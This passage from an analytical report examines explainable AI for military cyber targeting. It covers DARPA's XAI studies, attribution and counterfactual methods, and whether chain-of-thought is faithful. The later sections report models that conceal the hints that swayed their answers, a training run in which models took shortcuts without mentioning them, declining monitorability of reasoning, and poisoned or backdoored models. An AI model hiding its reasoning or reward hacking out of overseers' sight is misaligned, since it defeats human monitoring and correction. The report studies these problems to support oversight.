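| Mental model | Whether users understand the system and can predict its behaviour | She predicts how it will rank another server |
| Task performance | Whether explanations improve users' decisions | She rejects more false alarms than she would without explanations |
| Trust | Whether users know when to rely on the system | She accepts sound recommendations and questions poor ones |
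| Correctability | Whether users can find and correct errors | She identifies the missing hospital traffic and corrects the system |

DARPA labelled correctability "extra credit". The other measures test different things, so a system could do well on one and badly on another. For example, an analyst may like an explanation that doesn't improve her decisions.

None of the five measures directly compares the explanation with what the model computed. Asking users to predict the system's behaviour is a partial check, since a badly misleading explanation should produce wrong predictions. But this check would not detect an explanation that gives the wrong reason for behaviour that is easy to predict, as in Rudin's example of a model that appears to use race. DARPA also told bidders that processing times would not count in the evaluation, though they could matter a great deal to an analyst with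 24 hours to examine a target.

For the first phase, the Naval Research Laboratory planned four experimental conditions. Users would work with the XAI system and all, some, or none of its explanations, or with a leading conventional system that offered no explanations. Comparing the first three conditions would show what the explanations contributed. Comparing the XAI system with the conventional one would show whether a team had sacrificed accuracy to make its system explainable.

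### User studies of a game-playing AI

The programme's studies involved about 12,700 participants, according to Turek. About 10,800 worked without supervision, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 through the experiments in person or by video call.

*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), for example, describes a series of experiments by the Oregon State University team in which people tried to judge when they would want an AI to play a strategy game on their behalf.

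In the first experiment, an AI controlled a tank surrounded by four areas and repeatedly chose which one to attack. The researchers divided 124 participants, who had no special knowledge of AI, into four groups. One group received no explanations, another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that the AI focused on, a third saw bars showing what kinds of reward the AI expected from each action, and the fourth saw both. Over a two-hour session, participants predicted 14 of the AI's decisions, each before seeing the decision and any explanation. At the end they wrote down how they thought the AI worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

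Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the AI significantly better than the group with none. The reward bars helped more than the maps with predicting the next decision, but predictions in every group varied greatly from one decision to another. No group showed evidence of improving over the session. A developer who measured only the written descriptions would have called the combined explanation a success, but the results were much less favourable for the predictions, which are closer to what a user needs to manage a system.

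The researchers suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of an AI that had no coherent model of its own world. They therefore built one that predicted how the game would develop and searched through a tree of possible moves. Dodge and colleagues regard the full tree as a complete explanation of each decision, but it was so large that they had to show users only part of it. The AI scored the positions at the ends of the branches with another learned function, and even the full tree does not show how that function arrived at its scores.

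In the next study, 11 university students saw explanations from the new AI, and 11 saw explanations from an AI without a model of the future. The researchers counted comments about the AI's reasoning that drew on an explanation. Students with the new AI made 48 such comments, compared with 20 in the other group. Ten students with the new AI made at least one, compared with five in the other group. The students with the new AI also reported nine apparent flaws, while the others reported four. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small, and the number of comments does not show how many were correct.

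The team then noticed that participants were struggling to work out how to use the explanations. To help them, it adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s so that units could learn from what they had done. In the version for AI, a facilitator first describes the setting and the AI's objective. For each decision, the assessor considers what should happen, what did happen, why it happened and what to learn from it. The review ends with lessons from all the decisions together.

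After trying out the review process with index cards and 11 participants, the researchers ran a larger comparison. All participants received the same explanations of the same AI, but only some followed the process. They had experience of strategy games but no background in AI. Those who followed the process found significantly more of the AI's reasoning flaws, and a significantly larger share of the flaws they reported were real.

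This is the most useful result of the series for a military headquarters, because the researchers measured whether people found real mistakes and changed only the procedure. Two units using the same software could differ in how well they detect its errors. However, the result comes from games, where participants can watch a replay and see who won. Cyber planners may wait much longer to learn an operation's outcome, and may never learn what would have happened if they had chosen another target.

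### What the programme had learned by 2021

Turek summarised the wider programme's findings in July 2021. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that did not. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong and especially valuable in unusual cases. But the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Measured results could also change over time.

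The finding that people prefer explanations is the least informative of these, because people may prefer something that does not help them. The finding about wrong answers is more important for targeting, where analysts read explanations mainly to catch bad recommendations. Turek's summary does not give the size of these effects, so the findings are more useful for identifying conditions to look for in a new system than for predicting how much explanations will help.

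Turek also presented several practical successes. In one, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that read chest scans for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which is a common battlefield injury. It explained its readings by showing similar cases from its training data. Radiologists could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This is what DARPA meant by a good mental model, since a doctor who can anticipate the algorithm's output is more likely to recognise when it will be wrong.

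A team at Carnegie Mellon University applied explanation techniques to poisoned models, the closest any of these projects came to a cyber problem. Poisoning a model means tampering with it so that it makes a mistake whenever a particular trigger appears, such as a coloured patch in a picture. The team's tool let a person create and test possible triggers. People using it detected poisoned models better than the automated systems available in September 2020 did alone. The team also showed that an attacker does not need the exact trigger, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit the same model.

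In some cases, people did better when they could give the system information as well as receive it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley let users give a self-driving system written rules as advice. The advice made the driving safer and raised users' trust well beyond what explanations alone had achieved. Similarly, an analyst who could tell a targeting system about the hospital would have more influence than one who could only read its explanations.

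Turek spent the rest of his presentation on how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer, which was difficult with the programme's measures. Task performance is simple to score if a video either shows trucks being loaded or does not. Turek was interested in decisions made under time pressure and uncertainty, including those where every option has serious drawbacks. He proposed comparing a system's choices with the range of choices that experienced people make. This would show whether the system decides as they do, but experienced people can share a mistake.

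### Accuracy against explainability

DARPA began the programme assuming that developers usually have to give up some accuracy to make a model explainable, which it called an "inherent tension". Deep learning was often the most accurate approach and the least explainable, while decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, were easier to explain but less accurate. DARPA hoped to make models more explainable while keeping their accuracy high, and to give future developers a range of methods that balanced the two differently.

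DARPA illustrated the problem with a chart that placed deep learning near the top for performance and decision trees highest for explainability. The chart became one of the best-known images in the field, but DARPA labelled it "notional", its axes have no units, and it does not show experimental results. By 2019 Gunning and Aha were writing more cautiously that there "seems to be" a tension between performance and explainability. Rudin's examples from criminal justice and electricity maintenance are better evidence, and they show little or no loss of accuracy from using simple models on structured data.

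The programme produced some evidence that the two goals can support each other. Berkeley researchers developed Guided Zoom, which tells apart very similar things in pictures, such as variants of the same aircraft. It uses an explanation method to find which parts of a picture led to the model's first answer, then compares them with the evidence the model relied on in training. If they do not match, the system can change its answer. Turek reports that accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

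These gains show that explanation methods can make a model more accurate, but they do not settle Rudin's argument with the defenders of black boxes, because Guided Zoom keeps the original neural network and checks its predictions. To find out whether an interpretable model could replace the network, researchers would have to build both and compare them on the same task.

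## How explanations are produced, and how far they match the model

There are four main ways to explain why a model gave the relay server a high score. A developer can divide the score among the model's inputs, look for a change in the inputs that would have altered the result, use a model simple enough to read, or have a language model write out reasons. The closest public evidence to targeting comes from intrusion detection, in which models inspect network traffic for signs of an attack. Intrusion detection records describe, for example, how much data passed between two machines and by which protocol, and a target-ranking model would probably use similar data.

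### Attribution

An attribution method takes a trained model and a single record, such as a description of one server, and gives each feature in the record a share of the model's score. The best-known way to calculate the shares comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how cooperating players could divide what they earn together, even if some achieve more in combination than alone. If the players join one at a time, each player's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee applied this to machine learning in 2017 in a method called SHAP, which treats the features as the players and the model's score as what they earn.

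For a feature *i* in a set *N* of *n* features, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*S* is a group of features that does not include *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when it has only those features. The term in square brackets is the amount *i* adds to the group's score. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

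Suppose the ranking model uses three features of the relay server: traffic to the air-defence unit (M), an administrator account shared with a military network (A), and hospital traffic (C). With different combinations of these, it gives the following scores:

| Features | none | M | A | C | M, A | M, C | A, C | M, A, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

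If M comes first, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.40, so M adds 0.30. If M comes straight after A, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.80, so M adds 0.60. The six possible orders give:

| Order | M adds | A adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, A, C | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| M, C, A | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| A, M, C | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| A, C, M | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| C, M, A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
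| C, A, M | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average | +0.40 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

The averages add up to 0.60, which is the difference between the score with all three features (0.70) and the score with none (0.10). Shapley values always add up to this difference.

The analyst can see from this what moved the score, but not whether the evidence is true or how much harm the hospital would suffer. A would still contribute +0.25 if the military network had stopped using the account last month and nobody had updated the record. The −0.05 would be the same whether the hospital used the server for canteen menus or for patients' records. The model may have learned that commanders reject machines with civilian traffic, or only that servers with mixed traffic are rarely military. The analyst cannot tell which from the number.

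Averaging also hides how features work together. On their own, M adds 0.30 and A adds 0.10, but together they add 0.70. Shapley's method splits the extra 0.30 equally between them, so A's contribution is the 0.10 that the account adds alone plus 0.15 that depends on the air-defence traffic. Hospital traffic lowers the score by 0.10, but only when M is present. An analyst relying on the contributions would expect the score to rise to 0.75 if the hospital moved its traffic elsewhere, but the model would give 0.80.

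Three features form only eight groups, but twenty form more than a million, so software often estimates Shapley values from a sample of them. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of a record, collects the model's scores for them and fits a simple model to those scores. The analyst reads the simple model's weights. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models* (2025) points out that she also needs to know how closely the simple model matches the original near that record. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, two methods for neural networks, use the network's internals to trace how the score changes between a reference record and the real one.

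All these methods can give the model inputs that nobody has ever observed. A model normally needs a value for every feature, so to find the score for M alone, the software has to substitute values for A and C. The resulting record may be impossible. In network data, it might have an average above the maximum, or TCP markers on a connection that used another protocol. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) call this problem domain blindness in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. Training gives a model no basis for scoring an impossible record, yet the score still affects the explanation. Two models could therefore give the same score to every possible connection and still receive different explanations.

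El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the method uses only records that obey the rules of the data, makes the same random choices for both models, and gets the same information about those records from both. They also adapted SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to account for the rules. For LIME and one version of SHAP, their software repairs each artificial record. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, it only picks a more realistic reference, which does not rule out impossible inputs along the way. Even a record that obeys every rule may not resemble real network traffic.

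### Testing attributions on network traffic

El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared the usual and adapted versions on four public intrusion-detection datasets. They used a neural network and two types of model that combine many decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost).

One way to test fidelity is to remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and see how the model's output changes. El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced these features with their average values and measured how closely the attributions correlated with the effect. A perfect match would give 1, and a negative number means that the two tend to run in opposite directions. The results for the neural network, averaged over the four datasets, were:

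| Method | Usual version | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

Even SHAP's explanations fall well short of a perfect match with the model. A technical choice changed the sign of LIME's result in five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, including all four with the neural network. That choice, which a commander would probably never hear about, can make LIME seem either weakly faithful or slightly worse than useless.

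No method is clearly the most faithful across studies. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) tested the same four methods on 2,000 intrusion alerts, using a different kind of neural network. It found DeepLIFT more faithful than SHAP, while El-Mahmoud and colleagues found the opposite. Both papers rank SHAP above Integrated Gradients.

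Replacing features with averages in a removal test can also create impossible records. The output may then change because the record is strange rather than because the feature was important. Some researchers retrain the model without the features, but then they are testing a different model from the one in service. A removal test may also be uninformative. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), the fidelity score for an XGBoost model stayed at about 0.62 for both SHAP and LIME, whether the researchers removed the top three features or 82 of them. The model's predictions changed by a similar, moderate amount each time, so the test gave little indication of whether either method had ranked the features correctly.

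Researchers can also check whether explanation methods agree. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of configurations on each dataset, where a configuration is a model combined with an explanation method. The average correlation between two feature rankings was between 0.26 and 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some disagreement is legitimate because many pairs involved different models, which may rely on different features. But LIME and SHAP also ranked features differently for the same neural network on one dataset, with a correlation of −0.14. Either one of them misdescribed the network or they were measuring different things. An analyst who saw only one explanation would not know that the other existed.

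Explanation methods can agree closely with each other without matching the model. The adapted versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had correlations above 0.91 on two datasets and of 0.97 on a third. But both explained the same network and used the same rule to choose reference records, so they could easily be wrong in the same way.

Stability means getting the same explanation when the method runs again. In six of the 12 combinations, the usual version of LIME picked the same top features every time. In those six cases, the adapted version's overlap between runs averaged only 0.575, and in one it was 0.39. LIME's perfect repeatability had depended on how it generated its artificial records. The adapted version changed both the sampling and the repair of records, so the experiment does not show which change reduced the overlap. A method can also be perfectly stable while always giving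 the same wrong explanation. The term can mislead buyers too, because *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues, 2023) uses "stability" for an AI system's ability to keep working under unexpected conditions, not for the repeatability of its explanations.

Speed may limit how much testing anyone does. The adapted version of DeepLIFT took 6.7 milliseconds per explanation, and the adapted version of LIME took about 1.7 seconds. Either is fast enough for one server, but generating 10,000 explanations for a developer to examine before approving a model would take about a minute with the adapted DeepLIFT and nearly five hours with the adapted LIME.

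Explanations can also be manipulated, so a headquarters should not accept one merely because a standard tool produced it.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the input that would have changed the output. To find it, the software needs the model, the original input, a dividing line between the two outputs and a way to measure the size of a change.

Suppose the system recommends any server that scores at least 0.50. The relay server scores 0.70, but it would score 0.30 if it did not share an administrator account with a military network. One explanation is therefore that the system would not have recommended the server without the shared account. This answers the kind of contrastive question that Miller found people usually ask. The analyst can check it by removing the shared account from the server's record and reading the new score, which is much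 easier than checking an attribution.

The explanation is accurate about the two records it compares, but it can mislead about the rest. Removing the air-defence traffic would reduce the score to 0.20, and it is an equally small change if size is measured by the number of features changed. An analyst who sees only the explanation about the account may think the recommendation rests on an administrative detail, while the case will look much stronger if she sees only the explanation about the traffic. Neither explanation includes the hospital, because removing its traffic raises the score.

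Counterfactuals can be as unrealistic as the artificial records used for attribution. Suppose an intrusion detector flags a 40-second connection, and the smallest change that would clear it is to cut the duration to ten seconds. If the record also contains the amount of data and the rate per second, the duration can't change unless one of those changes too. With malware, the smallest change might remove a component that the program needs to run.

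Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, when they needed counterfactuals to test language models. An earlier method had produced medically inconsistent breast-cancer patients, so they used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. A targeting staff could similarly compare the relay server with a real server that the system did not recommend. This only works if the adversary's network contains a close match, which it may not.

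The reverse question is which features guarantee the output, whatever values the others take. For the relay server, M and A together are enough, because they keep the score above 0.50 with or without hospital traffic, but no single feature is. VoTE-XAI, a logic-based method, computes minimal explanations of this kind. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compared it with SHAP on attacks against 5G mobile networks. VoTE-XAI gave more consistent explanations for attacks of the same class and identified several features that matter in known attacks but that SHAP missed.

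This match with known attacks is evidence that the explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. If the model had ignored one of those features, a faithful explanation would have to leave it out. The paper nevertheless treats the match as a test of correctness.

### Models that people can read

A readable model produces an output from a record and shows the steps that led to it. A rule for detecting malware might flag any program that encrypts hundreds of files within a minute and deletes the backups. A decision tree might sort connections by protocol and duration, and the path a connection takes through the tree is the explanation. Rudin prefers this approach for high-stakes decisions because there is no second model that could misrepresent the first.

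A model can have too many steps for a person to read. In one experiment, El-Mahmoud and colleagues used a random forest of 50 trees, each up to ten questions deep. An analyst can follow one path of ten questions, but a full tree of that depth has 1,024 end points, and 50 such trees have more than 51,000. The forest combines the results of all 50 trees, so no single path explains its output.

The same experiment suggests that models for network data could be much smaller. The researchers ranked features by their attributions, removed the lowest-ranked ones and retrained four kinds of classifier on the rest. When they used the adapted SHAP to rank features and removed 85% of the inputs, the median F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell by only 0.7 percentage points. When they used Integrated Gradients and removed 90.5%, it fell by 0.9 points. Most of the inputs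 were therefore dispensable, but the experiment did not test whether a readable model would have done as well, because none of the four classifiers was a rule list or a single tree. Public datasets can also contain accidental patterns that make attacks easier to spot than they would be in a real network.

The inputs have to be readable as well. A network engineer may understand a rule about the average size of returning packets, but a legal adviser may not see what it has to do with the hospital. A readable rule can also be out of date, for example if it describes last year's malware and the malware has since changed. Rjoub and colleagues attribute much of the interest in AI for cybersecurity to the claim that it can detect sophisticated attacks that conventional methods miss.

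Ordinary rules have sharp boundaries. If "heavy" traffic means at least 1,000 messages a day, then 999 messages are not heavy. Fuzzy logic, which Maathuis has applied to proportionality, allows a statement to be partly true, so 700 messages a day might count as heavy to a degree of 0.7. A rule might give a server high priority if its military traffic is heavy and civilian dependence on it is low. Suppose the relay server's traffic counts as heavy to a degree of 0.7 and civilian dependence on it counts as low to a degree of 0.2. Fuzzy systems commonly take the smaller value, so this rule would support high priority only to a degree of 0.2. The system then combines the results of all its rules into a score.

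An analyst can follow this in ordinary words. But somebody had to decide that 700 messages count as "heavy" to a degree of 0.7, and the calculation doesn't include a reason for that choice. The number of possible rules also grows quickly as features are added. Ten features with three levels each (low, medium and high) give 59,049 combinations.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can take in traffic records, intercepted messages and intelligence reports as text, then return a recommendation with reasons. Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Users may see all of it, a summary or only the explanation in the final answer. The analyst gets reasons in ordinary language, but nothing guarantees that those reasons led to the recommendation.

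Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and each needs a different test:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. To detect this, researchers plant a cue that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs to write the text to reach its answer, but the words do not describe the computation. Researchers alter the reasoning and see whether performance changes as expected.
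- The choice or order of words carries information that a reader would not notice. Researchers paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance falls.

Much of the evidence comes from tests with planted hints. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

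These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. A second way of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main analysis, almost twice the earlier figure, possibly because the new hints were more explicit. The differences between kinds of hint may be more useful for targeting. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 53.9% of cases when it was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, but in only 35.5% when it was that the model had chosen the same answer in a previous conversation. A targeting system could easily receive similar cues, such as a note that a senior officer suspects the relay server or that the server was on the previous target list. The model might follow the cue but mention only the traffic in its explanation.

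A reader who sees only the final answer may miss even more. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An armed force would therefore need to know whether its analysts were reading the reasoning or the final answer.

Mayne and colleagues make a more favourable case. They tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do with a similar question. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions about health, business and ethics and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted their answers to related questions, with and without seeing the explanations. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy the explanations delivered:

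$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in predicting a model's behaviour that its explanations achieve. If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so NSG is about 33%. Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with NSG between 11% and 37%. This is a clear advance on a 2023 result cited in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024). In that earlier result, people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they helped predict the model.

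Models' explanations of their own answers were also more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This is a reason to be cautious about using a language model to explain a separate ranking network, as in the case where the language model wrote a true but irrelevant sentence about the relay server.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Nobody could have discovered this inconsistency from the first explanation alone.

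The difficulty of a task may affect how faithful the model's explanation is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but also that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to test whether they affect what follows, and reports that models sometimes bypass what they have written. The explanation for a routine recommendation that the model could make without any reasoning may therefore be less reliable than the explanation for a difficult one.

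Training can make written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a reward without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

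Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during the run. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Still, a supplier that trained a targeting model to write reasons its reviewers liked would put similar pressure on the text.

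Some developers have reported that the reasoning of their newest models is harder to monitor. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 a "substantial decrease" in how easily GPT-6 Astra's reasoning could be monitored, and said the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, although its reasoning remained legible. Anthropic has consistently found some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less of it in more powerful models.

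Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes faithfulness tests covering all three kinds of failure. An armed force would have to run its own, using questions like those its analysts ask. Because the rates in Young's experiment differed by 50 percentage points between models, the force would also have to repeat the tests whenever it replaced its model, as US Cyber Command wants to be able to do.

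## Why DARPA's definition does not carry over to cyber targets

One of DARPA's diagrams, which Gunning and Aha reproduce, explains the programme's aim with a picture of a cat. An ordinary system labels the picture a cat, with a probability of 0.93. The explainable system adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. Anyone can check the label and the reasons by looking at the picture. The same is true of the programme's other example, a video of two trucks performing a loading activity.

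DARPA defined explainable AI by what the user comes to understand about the system. That works well when the user can check the system's output against the world herself, but with a cyber target she may understand the system very well and still be unable to tell whether its recommendation is sound. For example, nobody can see by looking at a relay server that it supports an air-defence unit. That claim rests on traffic records, intercepted messages and inferences about who uses which address, and an analyst who doubts it can only consult more records.

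### Inputs without everyday meaning

DARPA's approach suits some physical targets. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch et al., 2023) describes a simulation connected with a planned European combat aircraft system. The user watches synthetic video from a drone flying ahead of the main force, while a recognition model marks vehicles as air-defence systems. Next to the video, a heatmap made with LIME highlights the parts of the picture that mattered most to the detection. The user then confirms the detection, rejects it or marks it for further investigation. She would have some reason to accept the detection if the heatmap highlighted a missile launcher, and good reason to reject it if the heatmap highlighted a nearby barn. Osswald and colleagues built the simulation to encourage discussion of ethics, and report no experiment on whether the heatmap improves users' judgement.

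The heatmap depends on the user to recognise a launcher in the pixels that the software highlights. With network records, an attribution method might highlight the average size of returning packets or the interval between connections, and most people would not know what these mean. A network engineer might say that short messages at regular intervals often come from sensors reporting to a central computer, but both a radar and the patient monitors in a hospital could produce that pattern. The interface could translate the numbers into "traffic resembles sensor reports", but this would be a new claim about the world that a test of the attribution's fidelity would not cover.

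DARPA did not want the video alone to make the explanation obvious, and its solicitation asked for structured data alongside the images. Users would still have had images to go back to.

### Changes between analysis and action

A claim that the relay server supports an air-defence unit has to be true on the day the force acts, but it can become false if the server's users change, even when its name, address and location stay the same. The claim that the trucks were loading when the camera filmed them stays true whatever happens later. Maathuis includes the dynamism of cyberspace and the unpredictability of conflict among the challenges for explainable AI.

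Suppose the system calculates the relay server's score of 0.70 on Monday, and on Wednesday the air-defence unit moves its traffic to another machine. If recalculated, the score would be 0.20, too low for a recommendation. Monday's explanation, in which the air-defence traffic contributes +0.40, would still pass a fidelity test because it accurately describes Monday's score. A commander who reads it on Thursday needs to know how old the traffic data are and whether anyone has checked the traffic since.

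DARPA expected its analyst to notice when a model became less accurate as the world changed. But a model whose overall accuracy has not changed can still give outdated advice about a single server.

### Evidence that the adversary has altered

Even with a faithful explanation, an analyst cannot tell whether the model's input matches the world, and an adversary can exploit this. Suppose the air-defence unit learns that its enemy looks for heavy military traffic, so the unit sends meaningless messages through a server that mainly serves a hospital. The model gives that server a high score, and the attribution correctly traces the score to the military traffic. The explanation is faithful, and it is also plausible because the adversary has planted the evidence that analysts look for.

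An adversary might instead tamper with the data used to train the model. Maathuis warns that this could lead a force to engage the wrong object or cause more collateral damage than it expected. A faithful explanation could help here, because an analyst might notice that an irrelevant feature accounts for most of the score. An explanation would not expose planted traffic in this way, because the model is working as its developers intended.

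The more data a decision-support system takes in, the more ways there are to deceive it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* makes this argument about forces that combine their own intelligence with commercial and open sources, and notes that AI can produce forged documents and synthetic images at scale. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) recommends that the United States covertly poison the training data of its adversaries' AI systems. This recommendation is not evidence that anyone has done so, but the United States should expect its adversaries to have thought of it too, since its own military academy published the idea.

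According to Gunning and Aha, the psychology team in DARPA's programme thought that users should explore the limits of a system, including ways to spoof neural networks. This would help against tricks that exploit a weakness in the model, but not much against planted traffic. A user with a perfect mental model of the system would correctly predict that it would recommend the hospital's server, but she could still be wrong about what the server does.

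### Forecasting what an attack would do

DARPA's definition includes an understanding of how the AI system will behave in the future. A planner also needs to know how a failure of the relay server would affect the network and the people who depend on it.

A model needs facts about the server and its users to classify it. Forecasting the effects of disabling it also requires facts about everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. The hospital's traffic might switch to a backup route within seconds, unless the backup runs through the same server. Staff might lose their appointment system for an afternoon, or lose contact with the blood bank. A model could correctly identify the server's military use but get these effects wrong, and an explanation of the classification would not reveal the mistake. An explanation of the forecast would have to state which connections the model followed,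 which it assumed, and where its information about the network ended.

Maathuis considers unintended effects a leading reason to want explainable AI in cyber operations, because they can cross geographical and digital boundaries and cause physical as well as digital harm. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) writes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations with confidence, which he considers one reason cyber operations have rarely had broad, sustained strategic effects. He expects AI to help mainly by easing the shortage of experts. If he is right, AI may let forces mount more operations without a matching improvement in their ability to predict the effects.

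### Few examples and fewer known outcomes

DARPA referred bidders to public sources of test data, including NIST and the competition site Kaggle. Almost anyone can label a picture of a truck, so large collections of labelled pictures are fairly easy to assemble. Labelling a server as part of an air-defence network takes intelligence work, and the label may be wrong. NATO attributes AI's inability to infer context partly to a lack of reliably labelled data for military uses of autonomy. The alliance's command for developing new capabilities told organisations proposing cyber experiments to use available, unclassified data and not to require large training sets (NATO ACT, 2026). These conditions make experiments easier to run, but a method that succeeds under them has not been tested on the data a targeting staff would use.

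A force could train a model on its old target files. The files show which machines commanders approved as targets, but the force may never have learned whether each machine did what the analysts thought it did. A system from Rutgers and GE Healthcare explained its readings of chest scans by showing similar cases, and doctors can usually find out whether a patient had a collapsed lung. A targeting system that used the same method might only show that commanders had approved similar servers before.

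Having few known outcomes also makes it hard to answer DARPA's question about when a system fails. Suppose a force has learned whether ten recommendations were correct, and nine were. If those ten were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the system's success rate would run from about 55% to more than 99%, so the analyst could not tell whether the system was excellent or wrong almost half the time.

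Maathuis recommends test beds and digital twins, which are simulated copies of real systems. Researchers know the right answers in a simulation, but they can only include dependencies they have already discovered. In *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, Preece and Cerutti (2019) want systems to have "tellability", meaning that people can give them important facts directly. An analyst could then tell the system about the hospital without waiting for developers to collect enough examples of hospital traffic.

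### Explanations that not everyone may read

DARPA ruled out classified data, so its researchers did not have to hide parts of an explanation from users without clearance. In a headquarters, an explanation can reveal how a force collects intelligence or what its cyber tools can do. People without the right clearance will see only part of the explanation and may miss the most important part.

Air-defence traffic accounts for 0.40 of the relay server's score of 0.70. Suppose the evidence of that traffic comes from a secret intercept that the legal adviser is not allowed to see. The evidence she can see adds up to only 0.30, too low for a recommendation. She can work out that something worth 0.40 is missing, but she cannot judge whether it is reliable. If the software rescaled the remaining contributions to fill the gap, the shared administrator account would appear to make up almost the whole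 score, and the explanation would no longer be faithful. Either someone with clearance has to assess the intercept or the adviser has to get access to it, because a better explanation method would not let her judge evidence she cannot see.

Hospital staff probably know the most about how the hospital depends on the server, but planners can hardly ask them without revealing the operation.

Secrecy can also keep developers from reading the rules their systems should follow. MRU's *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements* (2026) comes from a Lithuanian university project that tried to document NATO standards for dual-use AI systems, which have both military and civilian users. Military stakeholders confirmed that NATO's main cybersecurity policies were classified or restricted. Sulmeyer lists complex classification structures among the obstacles attackers have struggled to overcome.

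### From one user to a chain of people

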